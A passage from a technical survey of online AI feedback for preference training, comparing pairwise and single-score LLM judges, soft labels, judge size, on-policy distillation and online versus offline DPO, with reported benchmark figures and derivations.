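However, He and colleagues tested a weaker form of pairwise judging than the one in OAIF. They read the judge's choice from its written answer and averaged the accuracy over the two orders, whereas OAIF averages the probabilities before choosing a response. Under their method, a judge that always names the second response scores exactly 50%, whatever probabilities it assigns. Some of their judges came close to always naming the second response. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the human choice on 94% of summary pairs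 when the preferred summary came second and on only 28% when it came first.

The harmlessness prompt may also have lowered some of the pairwise results. The judge has to name the *more* harmful response, but the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", so the judge could easily name the less harmful one by mistake.

Wang and colleagues combined the judge's probabilities from both orders of the two responses, and found that the more accurate method depended on the judge. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 labelled pairs, GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy with pairwise choices and 88.0% with single scores. Llama-3.1-8B reached at most 74.2% with pairwise choices and 79.3% with single scores. They recommend pairwise choices for large judges and single scores for small ones, which supports OAIF's pairwise design as long as the judge is large.

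He and colleagues' own training runs also suggest that the difference matters less than the table implies. They used Qwen2-72B to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the results with the SFT baseline. Online DPO on pairwise choices and RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on single scores finished within two percentage points of each other on all three tasks. (The algorithms differ as well as the labels, so this isn't a clean test.)

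Another weakness of pairwise judging, more worrying for training, is that a change of style can reverse the verdict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers to everyday questions and had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the content the same. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The rewrite reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, even though the procedure combined judgments from both orders of the answers, but only 9% of verdicts based on scoring each answer separately.

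In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues gave an assertive tone to answers that broke one or more of three formatting instructions. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply for answers that broke one or two, while accuracy from single scores barely changed. The apparent robustness of single scores therefore probably isn't just a failure to register small differences. When both answers followed every instruction, single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time. Pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

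OAIF's prompts offer no such option, and its two responses, which come from the same policy, are often similar. Style may therefore decide many of the labels the policy trains on.

Single scores and pairwise choices can also set different training goals, even when they come from the same judge. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, had models judge the same material both ways. The two verdicts from existing models matched only 46% to 61% of the time, while those from the team's own 8-billion-parameter judge, trained for consistency, matched 66% of the time.

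### Hard labels, soft labels and dropped pairs

The average of 0.70 in the worked example contains more information than the label "A is better". The DPO loss in OAIF uses only the label, so a pair at 0.51 pushes the policy as hard as a pair at 0.99. Lee and colleagues kept the probabilities as soft labels when they trained their reward models. DPO can do the same by weighting the loss for each possible winner by its probability. With p for the probability that A is better, and h for the gap between the log-ratios of A and B, the loss becomes

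$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

The push towards a wider gap is now proportional to p − σ(βh), where p is the label and h is the current gap. At the start of training, when h is zero, a hard label gives a push of 0.5, a soft label of 0.70 gives 0.2, and a label of 0.5 gives none. For the 0.70 label, the push stops when σ(βh) reaches 0.70, which at β = 0.1 means a gap of about 8.5. A hard label keeps widening the gap indefinitely.

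Soft labels are only as good as the judge's probabilities, though. If a judge gives nearly every winner a probability of 0.99, its labels are effectively hard. Wang and colleagues found that having the judge write out its reasoning first tends to make its probabilities more extreme.

Another option is to drop every pair for which the judge picks a different winner when the order of the responses is swapped. By Lee and colleagues' figures, this would discard 18% of summary pairs with PaLM 2 Large and 56% with PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Online training can always generate more pairs, but each discarded pair has already used two judge calls. The remaining pairs are also likely to be the easier ones.

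Wang and colleagues' results suggest that dropping these pairs is wasteful. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, combining the separate verdicts from each order gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods give the same result whenever both orders give the same verdict, so the whole gain came from pairs whose verdicts differed.

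Forcing a winner on those pairs made the judge's stated confidence less accurate. Keeping the averaged preference as a number largely avoided this. A soft label seems best for these pairs because it keeps the direction of the preference but gives it little weight.

### Agreement with people

Guo and colleagues compared PaLM 2 Large's labels with the human labels in their three datasets. The two agreed on 73.2% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 69.8% of harmlessness pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Lee and colleagues report 78.0% on summaries for a model of the same name, but they kept only pairs on which the human raters were highly confident. They also had the judge write out its reasoning, which added 0.6 points.

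People don't agree with each other much more often than the judge agrees with them. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of 73% to 77% agreement between people on the summary dataset, and the judge is at the lower end of that range.

When the judge disagrees with one person's label, it isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose most people would prefer one response in each pair, and individual raters disagree with the majority at random and independently. For two raters to agree 75% of the time, each must match the majority on about 85% of pairs. A judge that agrees with a single rater 73.2% of the time then matches the majority on about 83%. On these assumptions, roughly 17% of the judge's labels are wrong, though about 27% differ from a single rater's. Even a perfect judge would agree with single human labels only about 85% of the time, so we can't learn much about the best judges from this kind of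 test.

Newer judges don't score much higher on such tests. On human-labelled pairs from the PandaLM benchmark, Yang and colleagues measured agreement of 70.1% for Qwen3-8B, 72.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 64.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Their own FairJudge-8B reached 76.8%. These judges could also declare a tie, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Guo and colleagues'.

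GPT-4o reached 87% on another benchmark, MT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues counted only pairs on which all the human raters agreed. All these judges are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

### What wrong labels do to training

If the judge's errors are random, they slow training without changing its direction. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels are wrong. At the start of training, those pairs cancel an equal number of correct ones, so the average DPO update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 17% wrong labels, 66% of the update remains. The variation between pairs stays about the same, so training needs roughly 1/0.66², or 2.3, times as many pairs for an equally reliable update. With 27% wrong labels, it needs 4.7 times as many.

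Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more data doesn't remove them. If the judge prefers confident answers whether or not they are correct, each batch pushes the policy in the same wrong direction. Two judges with the same agreement rate can therefore produce quite different policies.

Lee and colleagues ran a small test of how label quality affects the policy. They trained two policies with RLAIF, each on labels from a different prompt. One prompt's labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time and the other's 78.0%. Although the difference was only 1.9 points, human raters preferred the policy trained on the better labels in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length.

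But the reward model trained on the *worse* labels agreed more often with held-out human preferences (77.9% versus 74.2%). Agreement alone was apparently a poor guide to which labels would train the better policy, perhaps because the two prompts produced different kinds of error. The experiment compared only two policies, so it can't settle the question.

### Changing the goal through the prompt

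With RLHF, a developer who wants to change the goal usually has to collect new preference labels and train a new reward model. With OAIF, the developer only has to edit the judge's prompt and train again. Guo and colleagues tested this by asking for shorter answers on the helpfulness task. They trained three policies, changing only the judge's prompt. The "short" prompt mainly added an instruction to prefer the shorter response when two were similar in quality. The "very short" prompt rewrote the criteria so that the judge looked for the response that was both more helpful and shorter.

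| Judge's prompt | Average length | Human quality score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |
| No preference training (SFT baseline) | no figure given | 3.19 |

The tie-break alone cut the length by a quarter. This makes sense if the two responses are often similar in quality, since the tie-break then decides a large share of the labels.

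The shorter answers were rated considerably lower in quality. The "short" policy kept 60% of the original gain over the SFT baseline. The "very short" policy kept only 8%, and its 0.07-point lead over the baseline could easily be noise. Some of the loss may come from the rating method, because people often favour longer answers and the scores measured quality rather than how well a policy met the request for brevity. A user who wanted a 40-token answer might have ranked the three policies differently.

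The experiment shows that a few sentences can redirect training without new human labels, and that stronger wording has a stronger effect. Each goal still needed its own training run. Length is also about the easiest property to steer, since it is easy for a judge to detect and for a policy to change. Guo and colleagues suggest that the approach would also work for qualities such as impartiality, but they didn't test that.

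In early runs, the policy tended to continue the conversation by writing the user's next message, for example to say thank you. An extra line telling the judge to treat such responses as unhelpful stopped this.

Adding more and more criteria to the prompt may not work as well. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, found violations of 57 rules in 500 conversations. The rules were based on OpenAI's public specification for its models. Each judge saw the full list in one test and one rule at a time in another. Where the results differed significantly, the judges nearly always found fewer violations of a rule when it appeared among the others. The verdict on the whole list conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when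 the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Requiring a verdict on each rule in turn reduced the conflicts for three judges and increased them for two.

Liao and colleagues tested for rule violations, not for choices between two responses. In a pairwise comparison, leniency that applied equally to both responses would cancel out. But if a long prompt leads the judge to excuse a violation in one response that it would otherwise have penalised, the rule doesn't affect that label, and the label doesn't train the policy to follow the rule.

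## How large the judge must be, and other uses of a larger model

Most OAIF experiments pair a small policy with a much larger judge. Guo and colleagues tested how much the judge's size matters by repeating their summary experiment with smaller judges. The policy was always PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS), and the judge was Extra-Small, Small (S) or Large (L). Gemini Pro, another Google model, then compared the resulting summaries with those of four other policies. The table shows how often Gemini Pro preferred the policy trained with OAIF.

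| Judge | Against SFT baseline | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

A judge no larger than the policy was enough to beat the SFT baseline easily and to draw level with RLHF. Only the L judge produced a policy that beat offline DPO, which had learned from human labels. (Human raters scored the XS-judged policy much closer to offline DPO than Gemini Pro did.)

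Moving from the S judge to the L judge helped 2.5 to 3.7 times as much as moving from XS to S, measured in log-odds, which don't compress differences near 100% as win rates do. Guo and colleagues give no parameter counts, so the second step may simply be a bigger jump in size. Position bias doesn't explain the larger second gain, because in Lee and colleagues' tests the S model was already nearly as consistent as the L model when the order of the two responses was swapped, yet as a judge it trained a much weaker policy.

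The RLAIF column mixes the effects of judge strength and label freshness, because that baseline used a fixed reward model trained on the L model's labels. Fresh labels from the weaker S judge produced a policy about as good as the baseline's. The training algorithms also differed, but fresh labels seem able to make up for some weakness in the judge.

### Judges weaker than the policy

Guo and colleagues also trained an S policy with a smaller, XS judge on the helpfulness task. Gemini Pro preferred the result to the SFT baseline 77% of the time and to offline DPO 59% of the time, compared with 92% and 89% when the judge was L. So a weaker judge helped, though much less than a stronger one. Training with the XS judge beat offline DPO on this task but had lost to it on summaries. Both the task and the policy had changed, so we can't tell which made the difference. Apertus, an open model with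 70 billion parameters, has since been trained with a 27-billion-parameter judge.

A judge can improve a policy that writes better than the judge does. Guo and colleagues attribute this to judging being easier than writing, since the judge only has to recognise the better of two responses.

Suppose the quality of the policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. The better of two random responses is then, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge picks correctly in a fraction a of pairs, and its errors don't depend on how far apart the responses are in quality, its choice is on average (2a − 1) × 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. That is 0.37 for a judge that is right 83% of the time and 0.17 for one that is right 65% of the time. Any judge that is right more than half the time therefore picks better-than-average responses, even if it couldn't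 have written them itself, because the policy supplies both candidates.

The weak point is the claim that judging a response is easier than writing one, which seems plausible for tone, length or following instructions but much less so for facts. A judge that doesn't know who the president of South Africa is can't reliably choose between two names, and it may prefer whichever answer sounds more confident.

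Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that people find comparing answers easier than writing them, but that language models are often better at answering a question than at telling good answers from bad ones. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes a method that fits this view. A 13-billion-parameter judge writes its own answer, criticises the candidates against it, and only then chooses between them. If the ability to judge were independent of the ability to answer, writing an answer first should add little.

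*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposes measuring the gap by comparing how well a model writes answers with how well it tells good ones from bad and how well it criticises them. The gap could easily differ from task to task, so a weak judge that succeeds on summaries may still fail on medical questions.

### A weak scorer that failed online

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports what looks like a counterexample. It builds on *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), which used small models to label fixed datasets for larger policies. Afzali and colleagues gave a small model a new output layer that produces a single score, trained it on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, and had it label the rest. They weighted each pair of responses by the gap between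 their scores, so that confident labels counted for more.

Offline, this worked surprisingly well. In a preliminary test, they kept only the 30% of pairs with the most confident labels. A policy with 7 billion parameters trained on those pairs beat its SFT baseline 66.9% of the time, against 60.4% for a policy trained on human labels. (A separate reward model decided which response was better.)

They then used a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer online to label fresh responses from a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the share of responses that the separate reward model scored higher than the SFT baseline's.

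| Source of labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scorer, offline, weighted by confidence | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Weak scorer, online, weighted by confidence | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Weak scorer, online, Tao and Li's method | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| A different 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, online | 85.3% | 66.9% |

On summaries, online training with the weak scorer left the policy worse than where it started. The gap between offline and online training may be larger than this comparison shows, because its offline figures are identical to those the paper's main results give for another policy, OPT-13B. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the main results give 73.3% and 62.7%.

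However, another model with the same number of parameters worked well online (last row), so size alone wasn't the problem. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift. Their scorer had learned only from old pairs, and the policy's new responses differed from anything in them. Weighting by confidence didn't fix the problem, probably because a model's confidence is also unreliable on unfamiliar text.

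This is the stale reward model problem from RLHF, here with a small, narrowly trained model. It is weak evidence against a prompted judge, which doesn't depend on a fixed set of old responses in the same way. But it shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed dataset is a poor guide to how well it will work online.

Size also mattered little for the accuracy of these trained scorers. Across three datasets, agreement with human labels rose only from 62.5% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% for one with 7 billion. By the earlier calculation for random errors, one label from the larger model is worth about 1.6 from the smaller one. Size may matter more for a prompted judge, because its standard for a good response has to come from its instructions and general training.

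### Judges the same size as the policy

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) compared an equal-sized judge with a larger one for a model that answers questions about images. The policy was LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was either the same model or its 34-billion-parameter version.

On held-out preference pairs from three datasets, the 7B judge chose correctly 79% to 93% of the time and the 34B judge 91% to 99%. The effect on the policy was much smaller than this accuracy would lead one to expect. The policy improved on three of eight benchmark scores with the 7B judge and on six with the 34B judge, and got worse on the rest. On MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, its score fell from 43.9 to 40.7 with the 7B judge and to 43.3 with the 34B judge. Many of the other differences were under one point, so they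 may be noise.

A judge can therefore score well on ready-made pairs and still barely help when used for training. Two of the three datasets contain responses that someone deliberately corrupted or corrected, which probably makes the better response easier to spot than when both are sampled from the same policy.

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models take the equal-sized case further by using one network as both policy and judge. The judge therefore changes as the policy trains, and may improve as the policy does. The risk is that if the model has learned something false, it is likely both to write it and to rate it highly.

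Guo and colleagues consider self-judging promising because writing and judging are distinct tasks, but they point out that the judge must then be the same size as the policy. This could be a problem for a small model, since replacing the L judge with an XS judge in their experiments cut the win rate against offline DPO from 82% to 36%. Yuan and colleagues' policy judged itself successfully, but it had 70 billion parameters, so its success is weak evidence about whether a small model could do the same.

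### Imitating the larger model's answers

The policy could learn from a larger model's answers instead of its preference labels. The larger model, acting as a teacher, answers each prompt, and the policy learns to reproduce those answers through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Sharma and colleagues compared the two uses on prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the preference version, they fine-tuned each base model on answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO on the remaining 90% with GPT-4 or Claude as judge. In the imitation version, they fine-tuned the base model on answers to all the prompts. For the final evaluation, the judge also compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

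When GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers, adding preference training raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points for most base models. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers without preference training matched or beat that result for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and served as the judge, preference training added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a strong judge to make up for example answers from a weaker model.

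The result is more striking because the test favoured preference training, which optimises directly for the judge's preferences. Still, the evaluator also wrote the answers that the imitating policy copied, and it may prefer text that resembles its own, so a human evaluation would have been a better test.

They illustrate the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the policy's around the 40th. Imitation trains on 500,000 single responses, and preference training on 500,000 labelled pairs. Imitation reaches a higher average reward because the policy's own pairs contain almost no responses as good as the teacher's. Preference training could do better than imitation if the policy sometimes wrote responses above the 80th percentile.

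None of this tests OAIF directly. Sharma and colleagues used a fixed dataset in which each pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned policy. In OAIF, the policy's samples improve during training, so the judge gradually compares better responses than the starting policy would have written. This weakens the toy argument, but it still partly applies because the policy has to find each improvement by chance.

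Guo and colleagues did not include a policy fine-tuned on PaLM 2 Large's own answers in their comparisons, so their results show that a large judge is useful, but not that judging was the best use of the large model.

### On-policy distillation

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a weakness of imitation. The policy trains only on text the teacher wrote, so when it later writes by itself, an early mistake can leave it continuing from text the teacher would never have written, which leads to further mistakes.

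On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher assess the policy's own text, token by token. The policy answers a prompt, and the teacher reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

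where π_T is the teacher and y_{<t} is the text before token t. This is the reverse KL divergence, with the policy in first place. As *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains, it penalises the policy for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but not for leaving out some of the things the teacher would write. That suits a small model, which probably can't reproduce the teacher's full range.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes three ways to compute the loss: over the whole vocabulary, over the few tokens the policy considers most likely, or only on the token that it actually wrote. In the last version, each token gets the reward

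$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t|x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3 and the update makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, the reward is +1.1. On average, this reward equals the negative of the KL divergence at that position, so the version that takes less compute has the same objective as the full one.

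In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter policy was asked how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan. The correct answer is none, but the policy treated the question as pure arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from everything before it. A judge of whole responses might have penalised this one, but it wouldn't have located the mistake.

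Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The model had already been trained to imitate 400,000 worked solutions. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by further imitation would have taken 2 million prompts in all and 9 to 30 times as much additional computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to generate the teacher's solutions.

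They also cite Qwen3's developers, who raised a model's score on the same test from 55.0% to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours. Neither comparison includes a judge choosing between pairs, and mathematics is quite unlike summarising or chatting, so the size of distillation's advantage may differ on OAIF's tasks.

The teacher doesn't have to be larger, either. Thinking Machines Lab used an 8-billion-parameter teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one, although they calculated the compute as if they had used the larger model. The teacher does have to behave better than the policy, but a judge doesn't, since the XS judge improved an S policy.

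### Information, access and limits

The three uses of a larger model differ in how much information they get from it. A label carries at most one bit per pair, however long the responses are, so the 256,000 labels that Guo and colleagues needed for a visible change amount to at most 32 kilobytes. If 17% of the labels are wrong at random, each carries about a third of a bit. On-policy distillation gives a separate number for each token, so two 100-token responses yield 200 numbers. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to combining a signal on every token with text from the policy itself. But much of the extra information is about wording, and a developer may not care whether the policy copies the teacher's phrasing.

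Methods that get more information from the larger model also need more access to it. A judge only has to return a choice, so any model behind a commercial interface can be used, though OAIF's averaging also requires the probabilities of two tokens. Imitation needs only written answers. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's log-probabilities for text that another model wrote, and in its standard form the two models must share a vocabulary. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reduces the amount of data by using only the policy's 16 most likely tokens at each position, but the developer still has to run the teacher or find a provider that returns those log-probabilities.

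Labels also require the most computation of the three in the earlier example, which has a 70-billion-parameter judge, a 300-token prompt and two 100-token responses. The table uses the same rule of thumb for computation.

| | Judging pairs (OAIF) | Imitating answers | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the training text | Policy | Larger model | Policy |
| Signal | At most one bit per pair | A target for every token | A reward for every token |
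| Access needed | A choice between two responses | Written answers | Log-probabilities for the policy's tokens |
| Larger model's computation | 250 trillion operations per pair | 56 trillion per answer | 112 trillion for two responses |

Judging takes more compute than writing an answer because the judge reads long instructions and both responses, twice. This supports Sharma and colleagues' point that a model's preference can take more compute to produce than its answer. The answer can also be reused for other policies, while OAIF discards each label after one update. However, writing is slower than reading for the same amount of arithmetic, so the difference in time may be smaller.

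The methods also aim at different final policies. For a single prompt, the distillation objective can be rewritten as

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and a reward that measures how much more likely the teacher is than the reference model to write the response. Its optimum is the teacher, so a perfectly trained policy would match the teacher but not surpass it. Imitation with unlimited data has the same target. With a judge, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by the judge's preferences. That policy could write better than the judge, but only by raising the probability of good responses that the reference model can already produce.

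*On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli, 2026) provides some evidence that a small model can outperform its teacher when the teacher scores its outputs. (GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method that scores each sample against others for the same prompt.) The small model, which has 1 billion parameters, sorts documents by relevance to a request. It sampled several rankings, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored each one. On the validation set, the small model reached 0.762 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, while the teacher reached 0.742. Across 126 tasks outside the training data, the small model scored 0.681. It scored 0.666 when trained to match the teacher's distribution on its own rankings, and 0.656 when trained to imitate the teacher offline.

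There are two reasons for some caution about the lead over the teacher. On a smaller set of 11 unfamiliar tasks, the teacher did worse than the untrained small model, mainly because it failed badly on two of them, so it was not hard to beat there. Ranking a handful of documents is also much easier to explore by sampling than writing text, since a small model is far more likely to sample an excellent ordering of seven documents than an excellent essay.

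## Fresh responses compared with a fixed preference dataset

The main argument for OAIF is that a policy learns more from its own fresh responses than from a fixed dataset of responses, usually from other models. The original experiments support this less clearly than they seem to, and later studies reached different conclusions about when it is true.

### Two distribution shifts

Guo and colleagues describe two mismatches between a fixed dataset and the policy. The initial shift is the difference between the model that wrote the dataset and the starting policy. The gradual shift grows during training as each update moves the policy further from where it started. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset's responses before preference training reduces only the initial shift.

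They checked for the initial shift using GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, as the policy. They started with a preference dataset of responses written by GPT-2 Large, generated responses to the same prompts with PaLM 2 Small, and compared the log-probabilities that GPT-2 Large assigned to each response. It assigned clearly lower probabilities to PaLM's responses than to its own. This result is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the mismatch harms training. They didn't check for the gradual shift.

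A result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps explain why the mismatch could do harm. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A response gains probability if it appears in the dataset more often as chosen than as rejected. If the dataset could never contain a response, its ratio of chosen to rejected appearances is zero over zero, and the loss does not determine its probability. In a real network that probability still changes during training, because the same parameters produce every response. The further the policy is from the dataset, the more of its responses are unsupervised in this way.

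### The training curves

Guo and colleagues tracked how often Gemini Pro preferred each policy's summaries to the SFT baseline's. Offline DPO led at first, but its win rate dropped sharply starting around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. The pattern was the same with PaLM 2 Large as the evaluator, but this is weaker evidence because PaLM 2 Large had also labelled the online pairs.

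The drop looks like overfitting. By step 3,500, offline DPO had processed 448,000 pairs, which probably means several passes over the same dataset. Online DPO gets a new pair every time. The curves therefore reflect the benefits of both fresh responses and unlimited data.

A developer can also avoid the drop by stopping training early. Guo and colleagues in effect did this for their human evaluation by comparing the best checkpoint from each method. The better argument for online training is that its curve was still rising long after offline DPO had peaked.

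### Labels and responses changed together

Offline DPO used human labels on old responses, while online DPO used PaLM 2 Large's labels on fresh ones, so either the change of labeller or the fresh responses could have produced the gain.

The experiments with smaller judges suggest that freshness alone doesn't explain the advantage of online training. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small was the judge, the responses were just as fresh, but Gemini Pro preferred the offline policy about two times in three. The small judge's labels were probably much worse than the human labels, though, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from freshness.

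Label accuracy alone doesn't explain the gain with the large judge either. By the rough estimate given earlier, PaLM 2 Large's labels on summaries were no more accurate than single human labels, yet online DPO still did better. But one model's labels may be more consistent than those of many raters, and they may reflect preferences that Gemini Pro shares. Shared preferences can't fully explain the gain, because human raters also preferred the online policy.

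The missing experiment is to have PaLM 2 Large label the response pairs in the fixed dataset and run offline DPO on those labels. A clean comparison would use the same labeller, loss and starting policy for both methods, tune both equally well, and match the number of distinct pairs. The evaluator should be a person or model that didn't label the training data.

### A comparison with one source of labels

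Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to this setup in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human labels, treated its preferences as ground truth, and used it to relabel a whole dataset. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, they trained a second preference model, with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs and used it to label fresh responses. The policies also had 770 million parameters, and both methods used the IPO loss.

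Both methods therefore got their preference information from the same pairs. If anything, online training was at a disadvantage, since its labels came from a smaller model that only approximated the true preferences. Tang and colleagues also searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline training, but ran online training with a single setting that earlier work had tuned for summaries.

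They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT baseline, with the 11-billion-parameter model as evaluator. Online training generally did better at a given KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chat arena, a set of general chatbot conversations. Both methods got worse if training ran too long.

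This is good evidence that fresh responses help even without better labels, at least for small policies. It doesn't test OAIF, because a trained preference model provided the labels and no people rated the results. The two methods also used different amounts of computation.

### Why the order of the data matters

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training wins only because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the saved data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the new policy goes through the same updates. But when they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, even though the policy trained on the same responses and labels. The advantage came mostly from training on each pair at about the time when the policy would have written it. Chat arena was a possible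 exception, as shuffled data came much closer to online performance there.

Better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a fixed dataset from the responses of a finished online policy, which were much better than the originals, but offline training on it barely improved on the SFT baseline. Pairing responses from an early checkpoint with responses from the final one gave a clearer contrast in quality but didn't help much. Performance improved when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT baseline, so closeness to the starting policy seemed to matter more than quality or contrast.

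The offline policies learned the task their loss trains them for, ranking 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies ranked slightly under 50% of the same pairs correctly but wrote better responses. The dataset's chosen responses became less likely during training in every run, and their likelihood fell most steeply in the offline runs.

For example, suppose the policy gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.10 each, and training lowers these to 0.05 and 0.01. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, but a probability of 0.14 has moved to responses outside the pair, which may be worse than either. A fixed dataset may have no pair that would lower their probability again. In online training, the policy starts generating these responses, so the judge can reject them.

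This explanation also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffled data did about as well as online training when the loss only raised the probability of chosen responses. That loss never directly lowers the probability of a rejected response, so it causes less of this problem.

The advantage of online training shrank slowly as policy size increased from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. This trend is uncertain because the largest models trained for fewer steps with smaller batches, and the Chat arena results were unclear. Still, it suggests that fresh responses may be especially useful for small policies.

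### When another model's responses work better

But small policies also tend to write worse responses, which favours a fixed dataset. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources over two rounds of DPO. Each round used either responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset written by many different models, or new ones from the current policy. The same preference model labelled both. The table shows the change in length-adjusted win rate, in percentage points, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 instructions.

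| Policy | Starting win rate | Round 1: old / fresh | Round 2 after an old round: old / fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 / +9.5 | +0.1 / +12.8 |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | +12.7 / +5.6 | +3.0 / +12.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | +0.2 / −1.6 | +0.5 / −1.1 |

Llama-3, which had already had extensive instruction training, gained more from its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more from other models' responses in the first round and much more from its own in the second. Training on other models' responses and then on its own took Zephyr to 33.3%, while two rounds on its own responses took it to only about 19%.

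Sun and colleagues attribute this to two stages of training, in which a policy first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that when both responses are poor, the preferred one is still a poor example to learn from. Phi-2, the smallest policy, barely changed with either source, and differences of about a point at such low win rates could be noise.

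*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found this split between models. The study collected five responses per prompt from the policy and five from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model. A reward model then picked the best and worst of each five to form a pair. DPO worked better on Qwen's pairs for a lightly trained Mistral 7B model closely related to Zephyr, but better on the policy's own pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

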